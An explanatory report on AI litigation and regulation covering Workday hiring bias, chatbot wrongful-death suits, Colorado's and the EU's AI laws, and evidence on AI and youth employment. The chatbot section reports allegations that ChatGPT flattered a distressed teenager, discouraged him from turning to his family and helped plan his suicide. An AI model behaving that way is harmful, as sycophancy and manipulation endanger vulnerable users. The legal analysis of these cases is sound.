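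She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. The lawyer acknowledged that the employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin concluded that, without agent liability, it appeared nobody would be liable. Workday had asked her to leave the matter to Congress, but she thought Congress had already dealt with it by including the word "agent".

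Lin again rejected the employment-agency claim because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and Workday had not recruited him. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. This left only the question of disparate impact. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. Lin compared Mobley's hundred rejections to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him.

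The comparison was enough for the case to proceed, but it would be weak proof at trial. One man's hundred applications share his whole CV as well as his race and age, so anything else in it that put employers off would produce the same run of failures. The plaintiffs themselves cite testimony that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 13 applications per offer, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If every application had the same independent chance, fewer than one person in 2,000 would fail a hundred times in a row, but in a system that large there would still be many such people.

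Evidence about large groups is therefore essential, and much of the litigation since 2024 has been about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over about the age claim so that they could choose whether to join. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that if so, it was because the plaintiffs had plausibly accused the company of discriminating on that scale.

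In June 2026 she mostly refused Workday's request to throw out later additions to the suit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Workday must face claims under California law even from applicants outside the state, because it allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

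On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which would cover everyone who fits its definition without requiring them to sign up. On November 10, Workday filed an opposition and a motion to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of those 15,000 people. Each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features, one of which rates how well an applicant's skills match the job, and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

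These are serious problems for the plaintiffs. Computing a selection ratio for older applicants requires knowing who was older, although graduation years might allow an estimate. Workday has a weaker argument when it points out that the plaintiffs describe the same experience, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. People join a suit like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts would look alike for both groups of employers whether or not the tool was biased. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employers before and after the employers enabled the feature.

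Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, the people who joined would have to pursue their claims separately, and most would probably give up, since the expert evidence alone could cost more than a lost job was worth. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Mobley has so far established that a vendor can be a proper defendant, which helps other applicants even if he loses.

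### Two deaths and the law of defective products

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional people on the app Character.AI. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders back.

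Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from turning to his family and helped him plan his death.

Both families relied on two old branches of law. In *negligence*, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and thereby caused the damage. The Raines say, for example, that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. According to AI Productivity, a central allegation in the California suits is that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too inclined to agree with users.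 Some plaintiffs also claim *negligence per se*, under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts this claim in four of the eight suits described in a court motion.

Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the Raines' argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. These claims suit a plaintiff who can't find out what engineers knew, but they work only if a chatbot counts as a product.

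Courts have long hesitated to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. Character Technologies made the related argument that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' words, just as they would to read a novel or play a video game, and that a damages award would infringe that right.

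In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had not explained why a language model's text should count as the same kind of expression as words a novelist or game designer chooses to express something. Conway allowed the product claims so far as they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas in the conversations. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

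The line between design and content is clear enough for an age check, but much less clear when a plaintiff objects to a chatbot's warmth or habit of agreeing, since these reach the user only as words. A higher court might have clarified the matter, but in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement resolved the families' claims without a trial, but it left Conway's preliminary ruling as one judge's view, which other courts are free to reject.

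The Raines' case is still going. In its November 2025 answer to their complaint, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms of use by using ChatGPT under 18 without his parents' consent and by getting around its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk before he started using it. These points mainly concern causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. Many now make exceptions, for instance where the defendant could have foreseen the suicide. The warnings OpenAI describes may help it show that it took care, but they also suggest that its system had detected the danger, and a jury might reasonably ask why the conversations continued.

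In early 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered that the Raines' suit be coordinated with others against OpenAI, so that one judge could manage their shared evidence and legal questions. There were originally twelve suits, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is proceeding in federal court alongside the state cases because Judge Richard Seeborg found that they would not resolve all its claims.

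The causation question is harder when a user injures someone else. A widow in Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense, so the case may produce a ruling on the free speech question that the Garcia settlement left open.

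Families in these cases have one advantage over Mobley, which is that the conversations exist in writing. The Raines found their son's on his phone. A rejected applicant gets a two-line email and has to persuade a judge to order the release of any other records.

### Reasons for a refused loan

Credit law gives applicants some of that information without a lawsuit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that turns someone down must generally tell them within 30 days and either give the specific, principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The CFPB's earlier position, that a model's complexity is no defence, follows from the duty itself, which has no exception for lenders who don't understand how their models work.

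Suppose a lender's model requires 620 points and gives an applicant 585. The lender can compare her with a typical successful applicant and estimate how many points she lost for each difference. If her high card balances account for 25 of the missing points and her short credit history for 10, the lender should give those as its reasons. With an opaque model, the estimates depend on the method and on the comparison applicant, so two honest analysts may rank the reasons differently. A lender that can't give defensible reasons should not use the model to refuse loans.

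The notice can reveal an error, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and it gives a discrimination lawyer a starting point, but it doesn't show how other applicants fared. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI model for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and had sent some people inaccurate reasons for refusal. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.

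### Federal enforcement since 2025

The FTC has kept bringing AI cases, mostly over false advertising. It completed these three in 2025:

| Company | Allegation | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one | $193,000 | Notify past subscribers; make no such claims without evidence |
| accessiBe | It claimed its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | $1 million | Make no such claims without evidence |
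| Workado | It advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate, when a test on general text found 53% | None | Stop unsupported accuracy claims; email customers about the case |

These sums are small partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use its main route to federal court to get money back for consumers. The terms of the orders may matter more, since a company that breaks a final order risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. In September 2025 the FTC also opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to provide information. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

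The commission has reversed at least one of its earlier orders. In 2024 it barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The prohibition on deceptive practices had not changed, but the commission now took a different view of whether supplying a tool that could write fake reviews was enough to violate it.

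The larger change was to disparate-impact enforcement. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. Pinto Brown's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case* describes it as directing agencies to cease all disparate-impact enforcement. The order itself directed them to "deprioritize" such enforcement and review pending cases, but the EEOC later planned to close its disparate-impact charges, which came close to what the law firm described. In December 2025, the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

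Trump's stated reason was that the theory pushes employers towards racial balancing, because the easiest way to avoid a suspicious ratio is to hire by race. The concern has some basis, since the warehouse company could reach 0.8 by passing eight more women regardless of their qualifications, which would itself be disparate treatment. But an employer can also drop a requirement unrelated to the job, as Duke Power could have done, and the business-necessity defence protects job-related requirements.

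Agencies have also withdrawn guidance. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the AI documents the EEOC deleted included guidance it had cited in support of Mobley. The deletion did not undo Lin's ruling, because she had based it on the wording of the statutes. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit because an act of Congress and a binding regulation require it. Guidance mainly explains how an agency reads the law. Without it, employers have less help in testing their software and less reason to expect an investigation if they don't.

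A law can therefore remain in force while its enforcer stops using it, leaving enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted in 2025 that federal investigations would decline and that state agencies might take up more of the work. New York and New Jersey have since adopted disparate-impact rules, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. States are also active on chatbots. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

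Private plaintiffs can't fully replace the EEOC, because it can demand an employer's records before anyone has sued. Mobley sued in February 2023 and is still arguing about what the data contains.

Filing deadlines make the retreat from disparate-impact enforcement partly irreversible. A worker normally has to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the discrimination, or 300 days where a state agency enforces a similar law. Once the agency closes the charge and issues a notice of the right to sue, the worker has 90 days to go to court. A future administration could quickly resume enforcement, but a worker who missed that 90-day deadline because no lawyer would take the case will usually have lost the claim permanently.

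## Finding and filling gaps in existing law

Title VII already forbids the discrimination suffered by a worker whose deadline to sue passes after the EEOC closes her file. She needs someone to enforce that law, and a new prohibition would be enforced by the same agency. Before drafting a statute, legislators should work out where existing law fails. It can fail in four ways, which need different repairs.

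Sometimes no rule forbids the conduct. Suppose an online shop's software infers from a customer's browsing that she is in a hurry, and charges her $12 more than her neighbour for the same heater. If the price doesn't depend on her race or another protected trait, and the shop hasn't misled her, federal law generally allows this. A House bill would ban prices based on surveillance data, but in August Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced. Only a new rule could help this customer, though a legislature may reasonably decide to leave the practice legal.

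Elsewhere a rule exists but no public body enforces it. This is now the case for hiring tools that discriminate unintentionally, because the EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. Filling this kind of gap takes either another enforcer, such as a state attorney general, or changes that make private lawsuits easier, such as a longer deadline to sue.

A victim may also be unable to get proof. Say a college ranks applicants with software that marks down people from mostly Black neighbourhoods. The rejection letter doesn't mention the software, so an applicant has no reason to suspect it. Higher penalties wouldn't help her, because to get proof she needs to know that software was involved, and the college needs to have kept its records.

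Finally, the remedy can be too weak or too late. If a man makes a fake nude picture of a former girlfriend and posts it online, she may be able to sue him. But a judgment two years later won't retrieve the copies that thousands of people made over a weekend, and he may have no money to pay her.

The law can fail in several of these ways at once. Applicants like Mobley lack both an active federal enforcer and data on how other applicants fared. Reviving federal enforcement would help with both problems.

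### Looking for gaps across the economy

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of the economy federal AI policy neglects. It covers 684 federal documents about AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. A language model scored how fully each document dealt with 14 sectors and 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers then compared the scores with a three-round survey in which 272 experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5.

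For each pair of sector and risk, the researchers converted the experts' rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the sector's share of attention, which is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. For finance and fraud, a rating of 5 becomes 1, and 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the difference is 0.8. A second version of the score replaces the share with the geometric mean of the share and a measure of how much detail the documents give. If none of those documents went into detail about finance and fraud, the difference would be 0.86, and if half did, it would be 0.67. The researchers combined each sector's 24 differences, giving extra weight to large ones.

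Finance and health care ranked worst in the version that includes detail. The experts gave finance the maximum rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents mention it, and only 36 of those cover it in any detail. Public administration, which the experts considered less vulnerable, appears in 392 documents, 269 of which cover it in detail.

Finance may have more rules than this suggests, because the collection leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being written for it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, would not count. A sector that Congress regulated heavily before AI can therefore look neglected, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. They also give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and leave out state law. The language model's scores are another source of error, because the project that produced them had compared models with human reviewers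 on only six documents.

Older law is a less convincing explanation for the neglect of economic disruption, because displacement is mostly lawful and no equivalent of the lending statutes covers it. Only 36 of the 684 documents mention inequality or declining job quality, seven of them in detail. Sixteen mention the devaluation of human work, and none has detailed measures. The scores are most useful for showing where to check for the four failures.

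### Guidance and amendments

The easiest fix is agency guidance. It works when a law already covers the conduct but companies doubt that it does, as with the CFPB's guidance on complex credit models. An agency can publish guidance in weeks without a vote in Congress. But guidance cannot create a duty that the statute lacks, and a new administration can remove it just as quickly, as happened at the EEOC.

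An amendment lasts longer. In 2024 Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, effective January 1, 2026. The amendment covers discriminatory effects, so the state kept the kind of claim that federal agencies were abandoning. The legislature didn't have to create an agency or a procedure, because the older act already had both. But an amendment also keeps the older act's weaknesses. If victims rarely obtain the evidence to prove discrimination by a person, forbidding discrimination through AI won't get them that evidence.

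### A law against one harm

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries" made with AI or other software. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The rule covers most websites and apps that host user content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

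The Act fixes two of the failures. The criminal ban replaces victims' dependence on differing state laws with a national rule, and the removal duty gives them a fast remedy. To have the picture removed, the woman with the vindictive former boyfriend only has to identify the platform, without proving who made the picture or persuading a judge. The removal rule is the same for a forgery and a photograph, so Congress also avoided the hard problem of deciding which AI systems are dangerous.

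The remedy is still incomplete. A picture that she reports on Friday evening can lawfully stay up until Sunday evening, and she has to find each site that carries it. The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, so she may have to start again if someone crops the picture. According to National Law Review, the FTC has suggested that platforms use hashing, in which software reduces a picture to a short code and blocks later uploads that match it. Some forms of hashing also recognise slightly altered copies.

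The Act also does not let her sue for compensation. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual forgeries sue the people who make or distribute them. It passed the Senate in January 2026 but had not passed the House by August, according to Steptoe's list.

Fast removal can also take down lawful pictures. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but it risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves a picture up. Platforms therefore have a reason to delete first and check later, which someone could exploit by making false reports.

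### Colorado's two AI laws

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 tried to deal with many harms at once. It covered "high-risk" systems, broadly those that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or another important service. Companies building or using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Those using them would also have needed risk-management programmes, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. This was a sensible approach to the proof problem, because companies would have had to look for bias in their own tools even if no applicant suspected any.

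Colorado's original law never took effect. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (DLA Piper, 2026).

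The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires companies to inform people. From January 1, 2027, a company must notify people before software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. It must also tell the person how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used. The person can have false data corrected and ask for a review by a trained reviewer who can change the decision and doesn't simply accept the software's output. Companies must keep records for three years.

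A Denver applicant in Mobley's position would therefore learn that software had ranked him and whose software it was. That would save him some of the early work of a lawsuit. But he wouldn't learn how applicants of other races or ages fared, which he would need to know to show disparate impact. He could correct a wrong graduation date but not a low score, because the right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions.

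Companies have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose a company rejects 2,000 applicants and each review takes ten minutes. Reviewing everyone would take 333 hours, which the company could plausibly call unreasonable. If only one in twenty asked for a review, the reviews would take about 17 hours, which would be much harder to call unreasonable.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. People can still sue under the older discrimination laws, and the new act changes some rules for those suits. The bill set out how to divide fault between a tool's developer and the company that used it, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189*. The act also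 voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such software (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor accused of discrimination could not use such a term to make its customers pay.

The state published draft rules on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. The attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules.

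Companies will have duties under the replacement law for at least several weeks before the state can punish violations, because the court's suspension of enforcement also covers the replacement. According to LawFuel, xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to ask for a longer block, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides on that request. If the state finishes on January 1, the statutory deadline, xAI can wait until January 29 to file.

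### Europe's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act, also passed in 2024, aims to catch problems before a system reaches the public. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, including hiring, education and essential services such as credit. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, check the quality of training data and provide for human oversight. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, would have to examine its data for possible bias before selling it, so the first check would not be left to rejected applicants.

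These duties don't apply yet either. In 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The Act requires developers to use suitable data, for instance, but an engineer needs to know how much testing is enough. The EU asked two European standards bodies to work out such details, and the law presumes that a company following a published standard complies with the matching requirement. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

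The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the problem. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the revision did little to change this. She is right that postponing a duty doesn't make it cheaper to carry out. But a delay is a reasonable response to missing standards, provided the standards bodies finish them this time.

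Although the EU postponed some of its AI rules, companies have had to disclose certain uses of AI since August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes how the Omnibus also tightened restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The new prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026. Like Congress, European legislators were able to agree on a specific harm and act on it quickly, but they delayed their broader rules to wait for the engineering details.

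### The case for leaving the law alone

Colorado's reversal is good evidence for the view that legislators should have waited. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the courts' general rules on negligence, fraud, contracts and defamation can deal with most new technology, and that statutes written for a particular technology usually make things worse.

General rules last because they describe wrongs without depending on the tools people use to commit them. When a telephone directory in Georgia misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", the publisher could be liable for libel even though nobody intended the insult. Dickinson applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A developer can be liable for a damaging falsehood if it results from a defective design, or if the developer learns of it and doesn't correct it. By contrast, a 1901 Minnesota law requiring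 elevator operators in larger cities to have licences made sense only while elevators needed operators.

General rules also treat people and machines alike. *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that liability for fraud and libel should depend on what a person did and whom it hurt, whether or not AI was involved. Under such rules, a company has no reason to choose a worse method just because it is less regulated. Colorado's new law treats people and machines differently in places. It covers a machine-learning program that ranks applicants, but not a recruiter who ranks them just as unfairly by hand in a spreadsheet.

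The other argument is that early legislation produces mistakes. Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people and no central authority can collect it. After a century of study, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so legislators are unlikely to know which uses of AI will prove harmful on balance. Large companies then supply the missing expertise and help write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Officials can also choose whom to pursue with their new powers, and they may choose their political opponents.

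Colorado fits part of this account. Legislators passed a law, found it unworkable and replaced it before any company had to comply, and businesses that prepared for the first version wasted some of that work. Dickinson also warns that such laws become hard to repeal once out of date, but Colorado replaced its law after two years, and the EU amended its own in about the same time. So far the problem has been confusion and delay more than obsolete rules that nobody can remove.

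The historical argument also has a weak point. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the internet as a technology that existing law governed successfully, but Congress wrote a special rule for it in 1996. That rule, Section 230, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Dickinson considers it a mistake, but because it was in place, the internet's growth does not clearly show what general law can do alone.

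### Hidden systems and small losses

Dickinson admits that opaque systems make fault hard to prove under ordinary rules. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits someone, nobody may be able to say whether the code, the training data or an interaction between components was at fault. He suggests that courts could use existing law to make the manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. They could also presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it, and leave the manufacturer to prove otherwise. A court took a similar approach when it let Toyota drivers whose cars had suddenly accelerated continue their litigation, although their expert couldn't identify the software fault. Another proposal would compare the harm an AI system causes with the average harm that people and machines cause in the same task.

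These answers work well for car crashes, because crashes are unusual and the victim knows that something went wrong. But the college applicant doesn't know that software was involved, and because most applicants to a selective college are rejected, her rejection gives a judge no reason to presume anything. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a property developer who "intentionally" uses AI to screen out buyers with protected characteristics. That case is easy, but it doesn't show how anyone would discover a tool that screens out those buyers by accident.

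General law also handles small, widespread losses badly. Suppose a phone company's chatbot wrongly refuses two million customers a $6 refund each. Together they have lost $12 million, but none will hire a lawyer over $6. A class action can combine such claims, but many consumer contracts forbid class actions and require private arbitration. Dickinson says the public loses to industry in lobbying because each voter has too little at stake to organise. The same reasoning applies to lawsuits, and it undermines his confidence in judges, who can adapt old rules to new harms only if somebody brings them a case.

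Some harms also happen too quickly for courts to prevent. Dickinson doubts that legislators can weigh the benefits of deepfake laws against the loss of things like good political satire. That concern is fair for political advertisements but much less persuasive for fake nude pictures of a private person, where a ban would deprive the public of little and a court would act too late.

None of these problems requires a general AI law. Dickinson accepts legal changes that are "rare, modest, and general", and the credit rules are a good model. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing a loan, whether a bank clerk or a computer made the decision. A legislature could require large employers and colleges to give rejected applicants reasons too, without defining AI. Employers could not avoid the duty by switching between software and people. The duty would cost money, and like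 the credit notices, it would be of limited use for comparing applicants. It also would not recover anyone's $6. Both tasks require examining thousands of decisions together, which usually takes a public agency with the power and the will to demand the data.

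## Measuring and forecasting economic effects

Officials who deal with economic disruption also need data on large groups of people, and they have no complaint or lawsuit to show them where to look. Suppose a state labour department suspects that AI is causing a shortage of entry-level clerical jobs in insurance offices. It needs to know which of the clerks' tasks AI can do, which offices use it, and how hiring, hours and pay have changed in those offices. Hours and pay matter because an office can keep all its clerks and still need less of their work.

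The department also has to estimate what would have happened without AI. Suppose each office with AI used to hire ten beginners a year and now hires six, while similar offices without AI went from ten to eight over the same period. A weak economy or some other shared cause probably explains two of the four lost jobs, and AI may explain the other two. But managers who already planned to cut staff may have been more inclined to buy AI, in which case the department would wrongly attribute those planned cuts to AI.

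### Exposure scores, layoff announcements and the unemployment rate

An occupation is *exposed* if current AI can do or speed up many of its tasks. Researchers usually score exposure with O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people in each occupation do. In a widely used method that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a person or a language model judges whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if a language model alone could save that much time, and half if it would need extra software. For example, if an insurance clerk has 20 tasks, of which 8 count fully and 6 count half, the clerk's exposure is (8 + 6 × 0.5) / 20, or 55%.

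That score does not depend on whether any insurance office buys AI. In Canada, 35.9% of workers used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*. The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services but 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. Even among highly exposed workers whose jobs AI is likely to complement, only 53.8% used it. Occupations with high scores can also grow, as radiology did. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, cites estimates that the spread of current AI will affect 80% of the US workforce. That figure includes workers whose software now drafts a few emails, so it does not measure job losses.

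Layoff announcements record real job losses, but companies choose which reason to give. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales or too much hiring. The Globe and Mail reported that Amazon blamed AI for 30,000 job cuts. The newspaper also cited a study that attributed fewer than 5% of US layoffs to AI adoption. People who compile the announcements can add to the confusion by including workers whom AI did not replace. For example, a list in a report on AI and jobs from Rep. Foushee's office (2025) includes about 600 positions that Meta cut from its own AI unit while changing its AI strategy. A list of layoffs would also omit the town's forty vacancies, because the employers there dismissed nobody.

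The unemployment rate counts everyone who has no job and is looking for one, whatever the reason they are out of work. It leaves out a graduate who wanted an office job but took a café job instead, and one who stopped looking and went back to university. It can also hide a severe problem in a small group. Suppose a group holds 2% of a country's jobs, and employment in that group is 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Total employment would be at most 0.38% lower (0.19 × 0.02), and the drop would be smaller if some of those people found other work.

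In the United States, with about 160 million workers, that would be roughly 600,000 jobs. But if the shortfall built up over three and a half years, it would raise the unemployment rate by only about 0.01 percentage points a month. The official survey generally can't distinguish a monthly change of less than about 0.2 points from chance.

### The 19% gap among young Americans

The 19% in that example is a real estimate from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million US workers. The study followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and compared how employment in each group had changed since November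 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three, a relative gap of 19%. Of every 1,000 such workers in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed groups and 430 in the other three. By June 2026, those numbers were about 507 and 473. If the exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, they would have employed 627 people, and 507 is 19% less than that. Total employment in the age group fell only about 2%, from 1,000 to about 980.

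The 19% is therefore not the share of young people who lost their jobs. If someone who would have become an insurance clerk becomes an electrician instead, the exposed group loses a worker, the comparison group gains one, and the gap widens even though nobody is out of work. For the same reason, Lichtenberg, who cited a steep fall among young people in exposed occupations, and Smith, who cited steady youth employment, can both be right.

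Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there has been no widespread displacement. Even in the two most exposed groups, employment of workers in their late thirties and forties grew by about 10%. But the gap for the youngest workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations came from weaker hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Base pay also differed little between the two groups, although ADP's salary figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some exposed jobs.

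The strongest evidence that AI contributes to falling employment among young workers comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its Claude models, and whether they hand the task over or work through it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell mainly in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over, and was flat or rising where they tended to work with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the steepest falls in states with the most Claude use per worker. That comparison is weaker, because heavy users of AI may live in states whose economies differ in other ways, and the data cover only one company's models.

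### Other possible causes

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand, so hiring might have slowed even without AI. Companies were also getting used to remote work, which can make beginners harder to train. The researchers adjusted their comparison for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, its suitability for remote work and its share of college graduates. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

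| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
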